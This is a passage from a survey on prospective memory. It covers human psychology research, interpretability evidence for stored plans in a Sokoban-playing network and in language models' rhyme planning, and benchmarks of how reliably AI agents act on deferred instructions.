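According to McDaniel and Einstein's multiprocess view, people often monitor for cues, but an intention can also come back spontaneously. This should happen when the cue stands out or is "focal", meaning that the ongoing task already makes people process the cue's defining features.

The clearest test of this difference is an experiment that Einstein, McDaniel and others published in 2005. *Rational use of episodic and working memory* (Momennejad, Lewis-Peacock and colleagues, 2021) describes it in detail. Participants judged whether a word belonged to a category, such as whether a cat is an animal. Some also had to respond to the word "tortoise", which is a focal cue because they were already reading whole words. Others had to respond to the syllable "tor", which is non-focal because judging categories does not require looking at syllables. The experimenters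 compared how long the category judgements took with and without the extra task. They also varied how strongly the instructions emphasised the cues.

| Cue | Slowing of category judgements | Hit rate | Effect of stressing the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "tortoise" (focal) | Smaller | Near the maximum | More slowing, almost no change in hits |
| "tor" (non-focal) | Larger | Lower | Much more slowing, many more hits |

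If remembering always required preparatory attention, a nearly perfect hit rate should have come with noticeable slowing, so the small slowing for "tortoise" favours spontaneous retrieval. But it does not rule out Smith's theory, in which easy cues can need very little attention. Some later studies with a single focal cue found slowing and others did not. The question is hard to settle because a small slowing is easy to miss. If the true slowing were 10 milliseconds, and the measured slowing varied between people with a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds, an experiment with 40 participants would find a statistically significant effect less than one time in five.

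The two sides now disagree less than they did. McDaniel and Einstein's side now holds that monitoring rises and falls, and that noticing one cue can restart it. Smith's side stresses that attention depends on context.

According to a third theory, people slow down because they delay their ordinary answers to give themselves time to recognise a cue. Heathcote, Loft and Remington reached this conclusion using models in which evidence for each answer builds up until it reaches a threshold. If monitoring took attention away from the ongoing task, evidence for the answers to that task should build up more slowly. Several laboratories found instead that an extra intention raised the threshold and left the speed unchanged. Loft and Remington also found that making people wait a few hundred milliseconds before they answer reduces the difference between focal and non-focal cues, which fits this theory.

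However, when Anderson, Rummel and McDaniel told participants to answer cautiously and not to look for cues, their hit rate was no better than under standard instructions. Defenders of the delay theory replied that the instruction may have made people more reluctant to respond to cues. Four experiments by Ball and others then suggested that delay alone is not enough. The dispute is still open, but slower answers are clearly not a direct measure of attention. The delay theory also covers only the moment when a cue is in front of someone, so it does not explain why the cyclist starts to think about bread at five o'clock.

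### Working memory or episodic memory?

Someone with a parcel to post after work could keep the errand in mind all day, or stop thinking about it and rely on the sight of the post office to remind them. Keeping it in mind uses working memory, the small amount of information a person holds active at any moment. Relying on the reminder uses episodic memory, the long-term memory for events. Koslov, Mukerji and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Flexibility Improves Memory for Delayed Intentions*, call the first strategy proactive control and the second reactive control, and note that different situations favour each.

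Momennejad and colleagues worked out how an ideal agent would act if its perception and both its memories were unreliable. Their model gets a series of noisy glimpses of each item. An item has one feature that matters for the ongoing task and another that matters for the intention. After each glimpse, the model updates the probability of every combination of the intention feature i and the task feature j:

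new p(i, j) ∝ p(glimpsed intention feature | i) × p(glimpsed task feature | j) × old p(i, j).

The model's memory of the cue supplies the starting probabilities. The model then chooses whichever of four actions has the highest expected payoff: respond to the cue, answer "yes" or "no" to the ongoing task, or take another glimpse before the deadline. It learns what another glimpse is worth by filling in a table of values, much as Dyna-Q does.

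Momennejad and colleagues set cues to make up 5% of items, gave each feature ten possible values, and had a glimpse show the wrong value 40% of the time. If the memory of the cue is accurate, one matching glimpse raises the probability that the item is a cue from 5% to 42%, and a second match raises it to 91%. A correct ordinary answer earns 1 point and a detected cue earns 10, while a missed cue or a false alarm loses 10. If the item is a cue with probability q, responding to it as a cue earns 10q − 10(1 − q) points on average. An ordinary answer that is correct unless the item is a cue earns (1 − q) − 10q. Responding to the cue is therefore better when q is above about 35%.

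One match is enough to pass that mark, but another glimpse would either nearly confirm the cue or cut its probability to 23%, so taking one is often worth the time. If a detected cue earns 30 points and a missed one loses 30, the mark falls to about 15%, and mistakes about cues carry a larger penalty. The model then also takes longer over the ongoing task, because it needs stronger evidence that an item is not a cue.

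The model reproduces the main pattern of the 2005 experiment without any mechanism for dividing attention. It slows down when there are more cues and when cues are worth more. It slows down less for focal cues, because a glimpse that helps with the ongoing task also helps identify the cue. Momennejad and colleagues kept memory noise constant and compared the direction of the effects rather than exact times.

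They represented greater working memory capacity as less noise in each glimpse. This correctly predicted that people with low capacity would have particular trouble with non-focal cues. But it also predicted that people with high capacity would be faster at the ongoing task, which an earlier experiment had not found. Another prediction is that three cues should slow people more than one, even if each cue appears equally often. Human experiments had not controlled for how often each cue appeared.

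These tests mostly concern when to respond, not which memory should hold the intention. The model gives less weight to whichever memory is noisier, so it should rely on working memory when old cues interfere with the current one in episodic memory, and on episodic memory when the ongoing task fills working memory. *Neural Evidence of the Strategic Choice Between Working Memory and Episodic Memory* (Lewis-Peacock, Cohen and Norman, 2016) varied both conditions in people and used patterns in brain scans to study which memory they relied on. Momennejad and colleagues cite this experiment but did not simulate it, so the part of the model most relevant to stored plans is the least tested.

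People face this choice because keeping an errand in mind interferes with their other work. A computer program might lose almost no time checking each incoming message against a list of pending tasks, and it would then have little reason to copy the human compromise.

### If-then plans

People can make a cue more effective by deciding in advance what they will do when they encounter it. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer called such plans implementation intentions. For example, instead of planning only "I will take my tablets", a person plans "If I sit down to breakfast, then I will take my tablets." *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) summarises two explanations of why these plans help. One is that the plan makes the situation easier to notice. The other is that it links the situation to the action so closely that the person can start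 without deciding again.

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), a meta-analysis first published online in 2024, combined 642 tests of such plans and found benefits for thoughts, feelings and behaviour, with effect sizes (d) from 0.27 to 0.66. Here d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions* gives the overall and corrected figures, and Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a guide for product designers, gives the figures for different types of plan. The last column of the table converts d into the share of people without a plan who score below the average planner, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

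| Tests included | d | Average planner outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| All 642 tests | 0.36 | 64% |
| Behaviour only | 0.27 | 61% |
| All, mild correction for publication bias | 0.35 | 64% |
| All, strict correction | 0.15 | 56% |
| Plans in if-then form | 0.43 | 67% |
| Plans that only set a schedule | 0.29 | 61% |
| Plans that people rehearsed | 0.45 | 67% |
| Plans that people did not rehearse | 0.33 | 63% |

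The gap between the two corrections is larger than any difference between types of plan. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis of 94 tests reported an effect of 0.65, so the best estimate is now much lower. Sheeran and colleagues also found larger effects in people highly motivated to reach the goal. These comparisons are mostly between studies that may differ in other ways, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned people to rehearse or not.

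Better prospective memory probably explains only part of the benefit. Before an election in Pennsylvania, callers asked voters when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among those assigned to the calls, many of whom never answered, and 42.9% among the rest. Few people who miss an election do so simply because they forgot. The gain was larger for taking medication, which depends more on memory. In a study that Bayen and colleagues describe, patients tied their medication to an event such as breakfast, or to a set time, and imagined themselves taking it. Adherence rose from 57% to 78%, but the benefit had disappeared five months later.

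Experiments suggest that if-then plans work at least partly through spontaneous retrieval. In studies by Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer, people with such plans responded faster to their cue than people without them, even during a demanding second task, and did no worse on that task.

### Intentions that are already finished

A cue that prompts an action without further thought may keep prompting it when the action is no longer wanted. Psychologists call the resulting mistake, such as taking a second dose of a medicine, a commission error. Older adults are especially prone to commission errors in laboratory studies.

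To test for such errors, experimenters show the old cues again after the intention has ended. In the study protocol *Modulating prospective memory and attentional control with high-definition transcranial current stimulation*, participants judge whether pairs of words belong to the same category. Occasionally a coloured letter appears, and they have to press the key for that letter when a later pair has the same colour. In a final block they only have to judge the words, but the coloured pairs still appear. Anyone who presses the letter key, or has trouble not pressing it, has not fully dropped the intention.

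Commission errors are easier to explain if cues can bring intentions back spontaneously. Someone who believes a task is over has no reason to watch for its cue, so on Smith's theory the error should be rare unless people keep watching out of habit. The model by Momennejad and colleagues allows for another cause. Each cue in its episodic memory has a label for the occasion it belonged to, and the labels of recent occasions are easy to confuse. An agent could then remember the cue perfectly and still mistake yesterday's instruction for today's.

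If-then plans might make the problem worse. Breitwieser and Reinelt note that people have less control over an action once a plan has linked it to a cue. This helps a patient who keeps forgetting a tablet, but it is less helpful after the doctor has stopped the prescription.

### Reminders

Many people avoid relying on memory alone. An alarm turns a time-based task into an event-based one and makes the event hard to miss. In Smith and Bayen's terms, it mainly raises P, so people can still forget what an unlabelled alarm was for. Bayen and colleagues report that online calendars can help people with brain injuries who particularly struggle with prospective memory. Less is known about how constant use of such tools affects everyone else. *Between Alarms and Scheduling* raises the possibility that it changes how people store and retrieve intentions.

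A reminder works best when the person can act on it immediately. In a driving simulator, 99% of drivers obeyed a temporary speed limit under normal conditions. When something interrupted them after they had seen the sign but before they had slowed down, only 67% did. The sign had reminded them, but after the interruption they had to remember to slow down, which was a new prospective memory task. A phone alarm for taking medication has the same weakness if it rings on the bus and the medication is at home.

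Most alarms also don't protect against commission errors, because they ring whether or not the person has already acted. A pillbox with a compartment for each day does protect against them, because an empty compartment shows that the day's dose is gone.

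## Do trained neural networks hold plans they are not yet carrying out?

Psychologists have to infer from people's answers and response times whether they are holding an intention. With an artificial neural network, researchers can also measure what happens inside and change it. Such a network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed after training. Its activations are the intermediate results, which differ from one input to the next. A plan the network makes for a particular occasion must therefore be in its activations.

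### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations, such as what the network will do ten steps later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the later action, but the network may not use this information and may not have planned anything. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, although counting in twos takes no planning.

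A probe can succeed even when the network does not represent what the probe is meant to detect. Suppose a network chooses between two routes, and a probe is used to predict the one it will not take. If the probe can detect which route the network is about to take, it can identify the other by elimination. Sion (2026) encountered this problem in an experiment on unchosen routes, described in *Before the Choice*, and argues that researchers need separate evidence for three claims: that activations contain information about a possible future, that the network worked out that future, and that the information guides its choice.

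To support the last claim, researchers change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) looks for a story's later events in a model's activations. It treats this test as separate from testing whether a probe can find those events.

The three features from the first section add further conditions for a stored plan. The representation must exist before the action is due, without selecting what the network does in the meantime. Changing it must change the later action. The network must also use the stored copy, because otherwise it might be recomputing the plan from its current input at every step.

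### A network that plays Sokoban

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push, such as into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) study networks of the same design that learned the game by reinforcement learning. These networks had no built-in world model or planning procedure. In Taufeeque and colleagues' version, the network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and it lost 0.1 for every step.

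The network is recurrent, so it carries some of its activations over from one move to the next. It has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the board, so each number corresponds to a particular square.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 "path channels" that mark future moves. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right. Together, these values trace a route from the box to a target. The other 37 channels either mark things like the next action and the positions of the targets, or show no pattern the researchers could identify.

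The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. If a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase its last stretch, which lets an alternative grow. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the routes their probes found in its activations became better predictions of its later actions.

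To test whether these routes guide behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They altered the agent's activations to mark the squares on the short route as ones it would never use, and to mark the first move of the long route. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the choice concerned its own path, and in 56% to 81% when it concerned the path of a box, depending on the layer they altered. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in at most 34% of cases.

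However, the researchers renewed the marks on the short route at every step. The experiment shows that the representation guides the agent through a whole level, but not that an altered plan would last without this renewal.

Taufeeque and colleagues changed the channels directly, in 10,000 situations, to make the agent take a different next action:

| What the researchers changed | How often the agent took the new action |
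|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, marked on every square | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action, marked on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes and the agent | 88.1% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes only | 86.3% |
| Channels for the agent's path only | 53.2% |
| Paths of boxes, located with a probe | 82.5% |
| The agent's path, located with a probe | 20.7% |

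The channels for the agent's path scored lower partly because the test included moments when the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it is not. The probes did worse than the channels because they also give weight to activations that are only correlated with the plan.

These scores concern only the next action. In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network needs the plan it kept. At each step, they set the previous values of some channels to zero, so the network had to recompute them from the current board and its remaining channels. The network could still work out moves for those channels, but it could not use them to carry a plan over from one step to the next.

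Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain most of this difference, since doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

Sokoban shows the player the whole board at all times, so by the Markov argument an agent with unlimited computation would lose nothing by forgetting its plan. But this network can run only nine layers of computation between moves, which on hard levels is often too little to work out a route from scratch. It seems to spread its planning over many steps and keep the unfinished result. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a trained network can benefit from keeping a plan, as STRIPS did, because it saves computation.

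### A move that has to wait

The agent is already carrying out most of this plan, since it is usually pushing one box or another along its route. The clearest case of storage arises when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. For example, the agent may have to push one box right from that square and later push another box down from it.

The network has separate short-term and long-term channels. The short-term channels predict moves well up to about ten steps ahead, and the long-term channels are better for later moves. On each square, the short-term channels compete and the strongest direction suppresses the others, so if both pushes were in short-term channels, the network would lose one of them. Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so the network can hold "down" in a long-term channel, well before the first box gets there, while "right" occupies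 the square in the short-term channels.

The move down must then reach the short-term channel at the right moment. Leaving out a roughly constant term, the value of a channel at a given square is

h ≈ o × tanh(i × j),

where i, j and o are three signals that the network computes from the board and from other channels. The signal j lies between 0 and 1 and works as a gate. The long-term "down" channel feeds into o for the short-term "down" channel all the time, but the short-term "right" channel holds j near zero. With invented values of i = 0.9, o = 0.8 and j = 0.05, h is only 0.04.

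When the agent pushes the first box to the right, the new positions on the board cancel the "right" mark on that square, so nothing holds the gate shut. If j rises to 0.9, h rises to 0.54, and "down" becomes an active short-term move. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the short-term channel take over in this way after the first move. The long-term channel then faded in every direction except up.

This has all three features of a stored plan. The network keeps the content of the second push, that content does not control what the agent is doing now, and it later controls the agent without the network working it out again. The second push is triggered when the first box has left. A cyclist who wants bread has to notice the bakery, but this network does not have to detect a cue, because the move that blocks the second push disappears once the agent has made it.

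Whether the waiting push is also a deferred plan depends on whether the network is committed to it. The network can revise a route at any time, and Bush and colleagues show it changing which box it plans to push to which target. Its closest equivalent to a decision is the competition between short-term channels, which the waiting push has not yet entered. But if nothing changes, the push will go ahead without a further choice, which is nearly all that commitment requires.

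The contribution of the long-term channels is also unclear, because the experiment that reduced the solve rate by 57.6% disabled them together with the short-term channels. But the basic findings are not limited to one network, since Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and the same kind of competition in four others that they trained separately.

The network does not seem to keep plans it has set aside, at least for routes it could take immediately. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, both appeared in the activations at first, but within two steps the route with slightly stronger activation had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

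### Rhymes in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could choose the last word only when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it earlier and write the line to lead up to it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used a tool that breaks the model's activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. As Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) recount in *What's the plan?*, suppressing the "rabbit" features could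 change the whole line, for example to "His hunger was a powerful habit".

Jacopin (2026) reports in *Planning or Improvisation?* that, in a sample of 25 poems, when the researchers injected a feature for another word, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, changing the features altered the last word only if the researchers did it at the line break. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model does not always plan.

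Hanna and Ameisen derived two conditions for planning from this kind of evidence. A model plans a word if it has an internal representation that causes it both to output that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). They tested open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for these conditions, using prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to choose between "a" and "an".

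All the models did well when the answer was "a". When it was "an", the two smallest never produced it, the mid-sized ones sometimes did, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time. The models had features for "accountant" before they produced the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often got "an" wrong.

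Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the feature for "accountant" promotes "an" directly, simply because the two words go together. When they strengthened the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker than when the other features could change. The planning features therefore work largely through other features, including some that promote the article.

This is a plan for the word after next, so there is hardly any time to store it. Backward planning also differs from storage, because if "rabbit" already makes the model write "like a", the model is carrying out the plan from the start of the line. By contrast, someone who plans at breakfast to post a letter in the evening need not act differently until then. A stored plan could therefore meet the first condition and fail the second.

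### Does the model store a plan or look up the rhyme?

The Qwen models' rhymes seem not to fit this description, because the models appear to write most of the second line with little regard to its ending. Near the end of the line, features that mark its approach become active, and the model then retrieves the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line on the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with about 60% correct rhymes without interference. The wording of the second line also changed, but the new wording did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

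This works rather like prospective memory, with the approaching end of the line as the trigger. However, the model may retrieve only the sound that ended the first line and choose a rhyming word at that point, much as an agent with a good belief state can work out a plan when it has to act.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tried to separate these possibilities by finding where in the text the rhyme information is when the model uses it. They gave a model two versions of a first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the second version into the first at a single position and let the model continue. When this changed the rhyme, the model wrote a line like "and hoped that someone would appear". If copying at the last word changes the rhyme but copying at the line break does not, the model is retrieving the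 rhyme from the word itself.

| Model | Lines with the new rhyme after copying at the last word | After copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B made much use of information at the line break. Yet probes found information about the coming rhyme there in all the Gemma-3 models and in the largest models of the other two families. The smaller Gemma models therefore had information at the line break that they made little or no use of, so a probe alone cannot show that a model has a plan.

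The early layers of Gemma-3-27B rely on the last word, but around layer 30 of 62 the influence passes to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. This handoff resembles the one in Sokoban, but it takes place between layers, before the model writes the second line, so nothing waits for a trigger. The experiment used only five pairs of lines. It also leaves open whether the model has picked a word at the line break or only a sound, though choosing a sound would already be a partial plan.

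Maar and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion. They altered the activations at the end of the first line in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and could change the rhyme in all of them. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. Second lines written after the alteration generally led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to their own, so the models had been choosing earlier words to fit the new rhyme.

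This seems to contradict Hanna and Ameisen's finding for Qwen, but their test was less sensitive in one respect. They kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it filled in the last word, so the wording of the line had less to contribute. Both findings may also be partly right, since Maar and colleagues saw weaker planning in smaller models.

Their result has another weakness as evidence that models store plans. In most models the alteration worked best at the last word of the first line, where it may make the model behave as though that line had ended differently. A model with a different first line will write a different second line whether or not it has stored a plan. Only four of the models, versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, also responded strongly at the line break.

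In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that account for most of the effect. These heads draw on the end of the first line throughout the second, but they strongly affect word choice only at certain points, usually towards the end, when the rhyme becomes relevant. Apart from the Sokoban network's long-term channels, this is perhaps the closest thing researchers have found to a plan held for later, although it is held for less than a line.

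Small models may be unable to hold a plan even that long. Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found no sign of a plan at the line break. When he strengthened features for a rhyming word there, the models wrote it as the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the ending six words later did not change. Replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without replacement. Jacopin's method of finding features favours those that directly promote a word, so the first test could have missed a subtler plan. He thinks his results limit how widely the Claude finding applies but do not refute it.

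### Newer models and longer plans

Anthropic has since looked for the same behaviour in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences. According to Anthropic's post on the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the sentences for one couplet show the model planning in advance to end on "rabbit".

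The method also works in reverse, so researchers can edit the sentence and turn it back into activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that changing "rabbit" to "mouse" this way made the line end in "mouse" about half the time. It also offers a weaker reading of such edits, in which the edit adds new content that the model follows as it would follow a prompt, even if it had no plan before. This objection applies less to experiments that suppress an existing feature, because suppression adds no new word for the model to follow.

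There is little evidence of longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even in their largest model, though they found a few features for phrases, such as one that promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night". *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested how many steps of planning a model can learn to do in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Models discovered deeper strategies than earlier work had suggested, but still did far worse than models trained on problems of gradually increasing length. With such training, even small models have planned nearly perfectly over at least 15 steps. Models therefore seem to be limited by the difficulty of discovering the method during ordinary training rather than of carrying it out. Models can also write down intermediate steps, which none of these experiments on hidden planning allowed.

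How far ahead a model plans also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that activations contained information mainly about the next few tokens when a model generated text from a formal grammar, but about much later tokens when it had to find a path through a graph. The activations also contained information about correct paths the model did not take, about 7.6 times as much as about unrelated paths on short problems but only about 1.5 times as much on long ones.

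Such an unchosen path might be a shelved plan, but information about it may also come from the description of the graph. Sion designed a test to exclude some simpler explanations like this one, using pairs of problems that differed in which unchosen route continued. The probe identified the right route 52.1% of the time, not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. Sion stresses that the model may still have represented the route in a way the probe missed. But so far there is no good evidence that language models keep shelved plans in their activations.

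### Plans and trained responses

The plans in these experiments last for one puzzle or one passage, and each serves a task the network is already working on. The agent has to move the first box before the second, but both moves are part of solving the same level, and the rhyme belongs to the couplet the model is writing.

A response that training built into the weights, like the file-forwarding reflex in the first section, can last much longer. It could still work after months without use, but the network never formed it as a plan for a particular occasion. The Sokoban network contains something of both kinds. The weights that extend a route by one square are the same in every level, while the route exists only in the activations for the current level. Clearing the activations would remove the route but leave the network able to make another.

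This difference suggests a test for the slides assistant. If the assistant holds a plan in its activations at 14:59, before the manager's approval arrives, researchers should be able to change its representation from "send the slides" to "tell the user", and the assistant should then tell the user at 15:00. If it relies on a trained response instead, there would be no representation of this particular errand to change before the notice came in.

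The test would have to account for the fact that the user's 9:00 request is usually still in the text that a language model receives. The model could reread it at 15:00 and work out what to do then. A model that did this reliably would be a good assistant without holding any plan in its activations during the day.

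## How well do language model agents carry out deferred instructions?

Several tests from 2026 measure how reliably language models act on a request when it falls due. They record only what a model does, and a missed errand can have more than one cause. If the slides go out at the wrong time or not at all, the assistant has probably failed in one of four ways:

| Failure | In the slides example | Test that comes closest to isolating it |
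|---|---|---|
| Losing the instruction | The assistant can no longer recall the 9:00 request | The factual questions in *TriggerBench* |
| Not noticing the trigger | The approval appears on the screen, and the assistant carries on with its spreadsheet | The positive cases in *TriggerBench* |
| Not looking for the trigger | The approval sits in an inbox that the assistant never opens | The hidden channels in PM-Bench |
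| Acting when nothing is due | The assistant sends the slides at 11:00, or after the user has cancelled | The negative cases in *TriggerBench* and the false alarms in PM-Bench |

### A simulated week of errands

Liu and Gabriel's PM-Bench adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use, into a text simulation of seven days and 80 steps. At each step the agent reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ordinary activities to move the day along. It can also select errands from a menu that mixes those still open that day with lures, which are actions nobody has asked for. The user cancels two of the 83 errands, which leaves 81 to score.

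An errand's trigger may appear in the scene, on the clock or in another channel, such as email, a bank balance or an appointment portal. The agent always sees the scene but has to query the clock and the other channels. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), which uses the same week as a case study, reports 42 errands with triggers in the scene, 26 on the clock and 15 in other channels.

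Seven errands carry over from an earlier day. For example, the agent learns one day that it should bring a pickup code when it notices the light on a package locker, and the light comes on a day later. Another complication is that 11 updates cancel, reschedule or change an errand. An agent waiting for one event may hear that it should wait for a text message instead, and acting on the old event then counts as a mistake.

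The main score is Set-F1. Over the whole week, let TP be the number of due errands that the agent selected, FP the number of selections that were not due, and FN the number of due errands that it failed to select. Then

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Suppose three errands are due at one step: sending a budget note, answering a call that has moved, and checking in with a manager. An agent that does the first two has TP = 2, FP = 0 and FN = 1, so it scores 4/5, or 80%. An agent that sends only the note and selects one irrelevant action has TP = 1, FP = 1 and FN = 2, so it scores 2/5, or 40%. An agent that never acts scores zero. An agent that selected the maximum of eight actions at every step would score only 22% even if it caught all 81 errands, because it would also make 559 wrong selections.

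### What the best score was

The paper's abstract attributes the best result, 65.1%, to an agent running GPT-5.4. In the results tables, however, 65.1% is the average of eight models in one set-up, where GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. The next best score was 78.9%, from GPT-5.3-Codex with no extra help. Zhao and Wu (2026) repeat the error in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, where they compare the 82.9% that a single model reached with their memory software to a previous best of 65.1%, which makes the improvement look much larger than it was.

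Liu and Gabriel ran each model once in each of eight set-ups. The baseline gave the model no help, and another set-up had it keep a to-do list. Three set-ups used a "heartbeat", a periodic nudge to consider checking the hidden channels. In one, the model decided whether to switch the heartbeat on. In the other two, the software sent it every 60 or 30 minutes. The last three set-ups used a team of three specialist agents to propose queries and errands. The software ran all the queries, and either a coordinator chose the errands or the specialists chose them by vote.

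The table gives averages over the eight models, except for wrong selections, which are totals. The last column combines the separate results for each channel.

| Set-up | Set-F1 | Wrong selections | Clock errands done on time | Errands on other hidden channels done on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.0% | 199 | 46.4% | 3.3% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 45.3% | 1.7% |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 178 | 54.7% | 10.0% |
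| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 55.2% | 10.8% |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 60.4% | 15.8% |
| Team with coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 60.4% | 5.0% |
| Team, majority vote | 37.2% | 655 | 67.7% | 16.7% |
| Team, unanimous vote | 35.3% | 279 | 49.5% | 3.3% |

The optional heartbeat's lead depends on one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% in the baseline to 71.9% with the optional heartbeat. Without that model, the optional heartbeat would average 64.1% and the to-do list 65.0%. Each model was run only once per set-up, so some of Qwen3-8B's gain could easily be luck.

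The to-do list could hold only five items, though a typical day has about a dozen errands. The model also had to record each errand by its menu label, such as "task_7", and the software reshuffles these labels every day, so a note made on Monday about an errand for Tuesday could point to the wrong action. With the list, models completed 21 of 56 errands that carried over from an earlier day, compared with 25 without it. The difference is small, and these limits make the experiment a poor test of whether writing plans down helps.

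### Looking for the trigger

The models had the most trouble with hidden channels. In the baseline, the eight models together carried out only 4 of 120 errands that depended on a channel other than the clock. They rarely checked the channels, making 106 queries in total, or about 13 per simulated week. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed an errand because it never opened the channel with news of a library hold, and nothing in the scene gave it a hint. Set-F1 doesn't penalise queries, so an agent could have checked all 11 channels at every step without losing points.

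But looking more often was not enough. The teams made 1,661 queries, and the coordinator still got only 5% of these errands right. Majority voting on the same evidence got 16.7% right, so the coordinator may have missed useful information. But the voters also made more than twice as many wrong selections, and an agent that selects more actions will get more errands right by chance.

The fixed heartbeats had a similar trade-off. Compared with the baseline, a nudge every 30 minutes helped the models with both kinds of hidden trigger, but wrong selections rose from 199 to 489 and the average score fell. Agents that missed fewer errands often did so by acting when nothing was due.

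Bei and colleagues ran the same week in November 2026 with five other models. Without a memory system, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Errands done on time | False alarms in the week | Set-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 18 | 52.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46% | 23 | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 19 | 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 46 | 45.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 33% | 18 | 42.2% |

Haiku carried out four more errands on time than Sonnet, but it scored lower because it raised 28 more false alarms. These scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones because Bei and colleagues switched off extended reasoning, and the agents in the two studies may have differed in how much of the earlier conversation they could reread. Sonnet reached 76.0% with the memory software that the researchers were testing, so 52.2% was not its limit. All five models are older than the best ones available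 by then, so the table probably understates what current agents can do.

### Dangers mentioned in passing

In PM-Bench, the agent is explicitly told about every errand, whereas in most of *TriggerBench* the user never asks for anything. For example, a user mentions that they will share their screen in a video call with a client. Some turns later, they say that their part of the presentation is over and that they are about to open their bank account. A good assistant would remind them to stop sharing first.

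There are 1,265 such tasks, built from 488 situations. In the clean positive cases, the user makes only the remark that should prompt the reminder. In the overloaded cases, the user also makes an unrelated request, such as asking how long a rent payment takes to clear. In the negative cases, the danger has passed, perhaps because the client pointed out the shared screen and the user stopped sharing, so the assistant should not bring it up. A second language model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

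| Model | Clean positive | Overloaded positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
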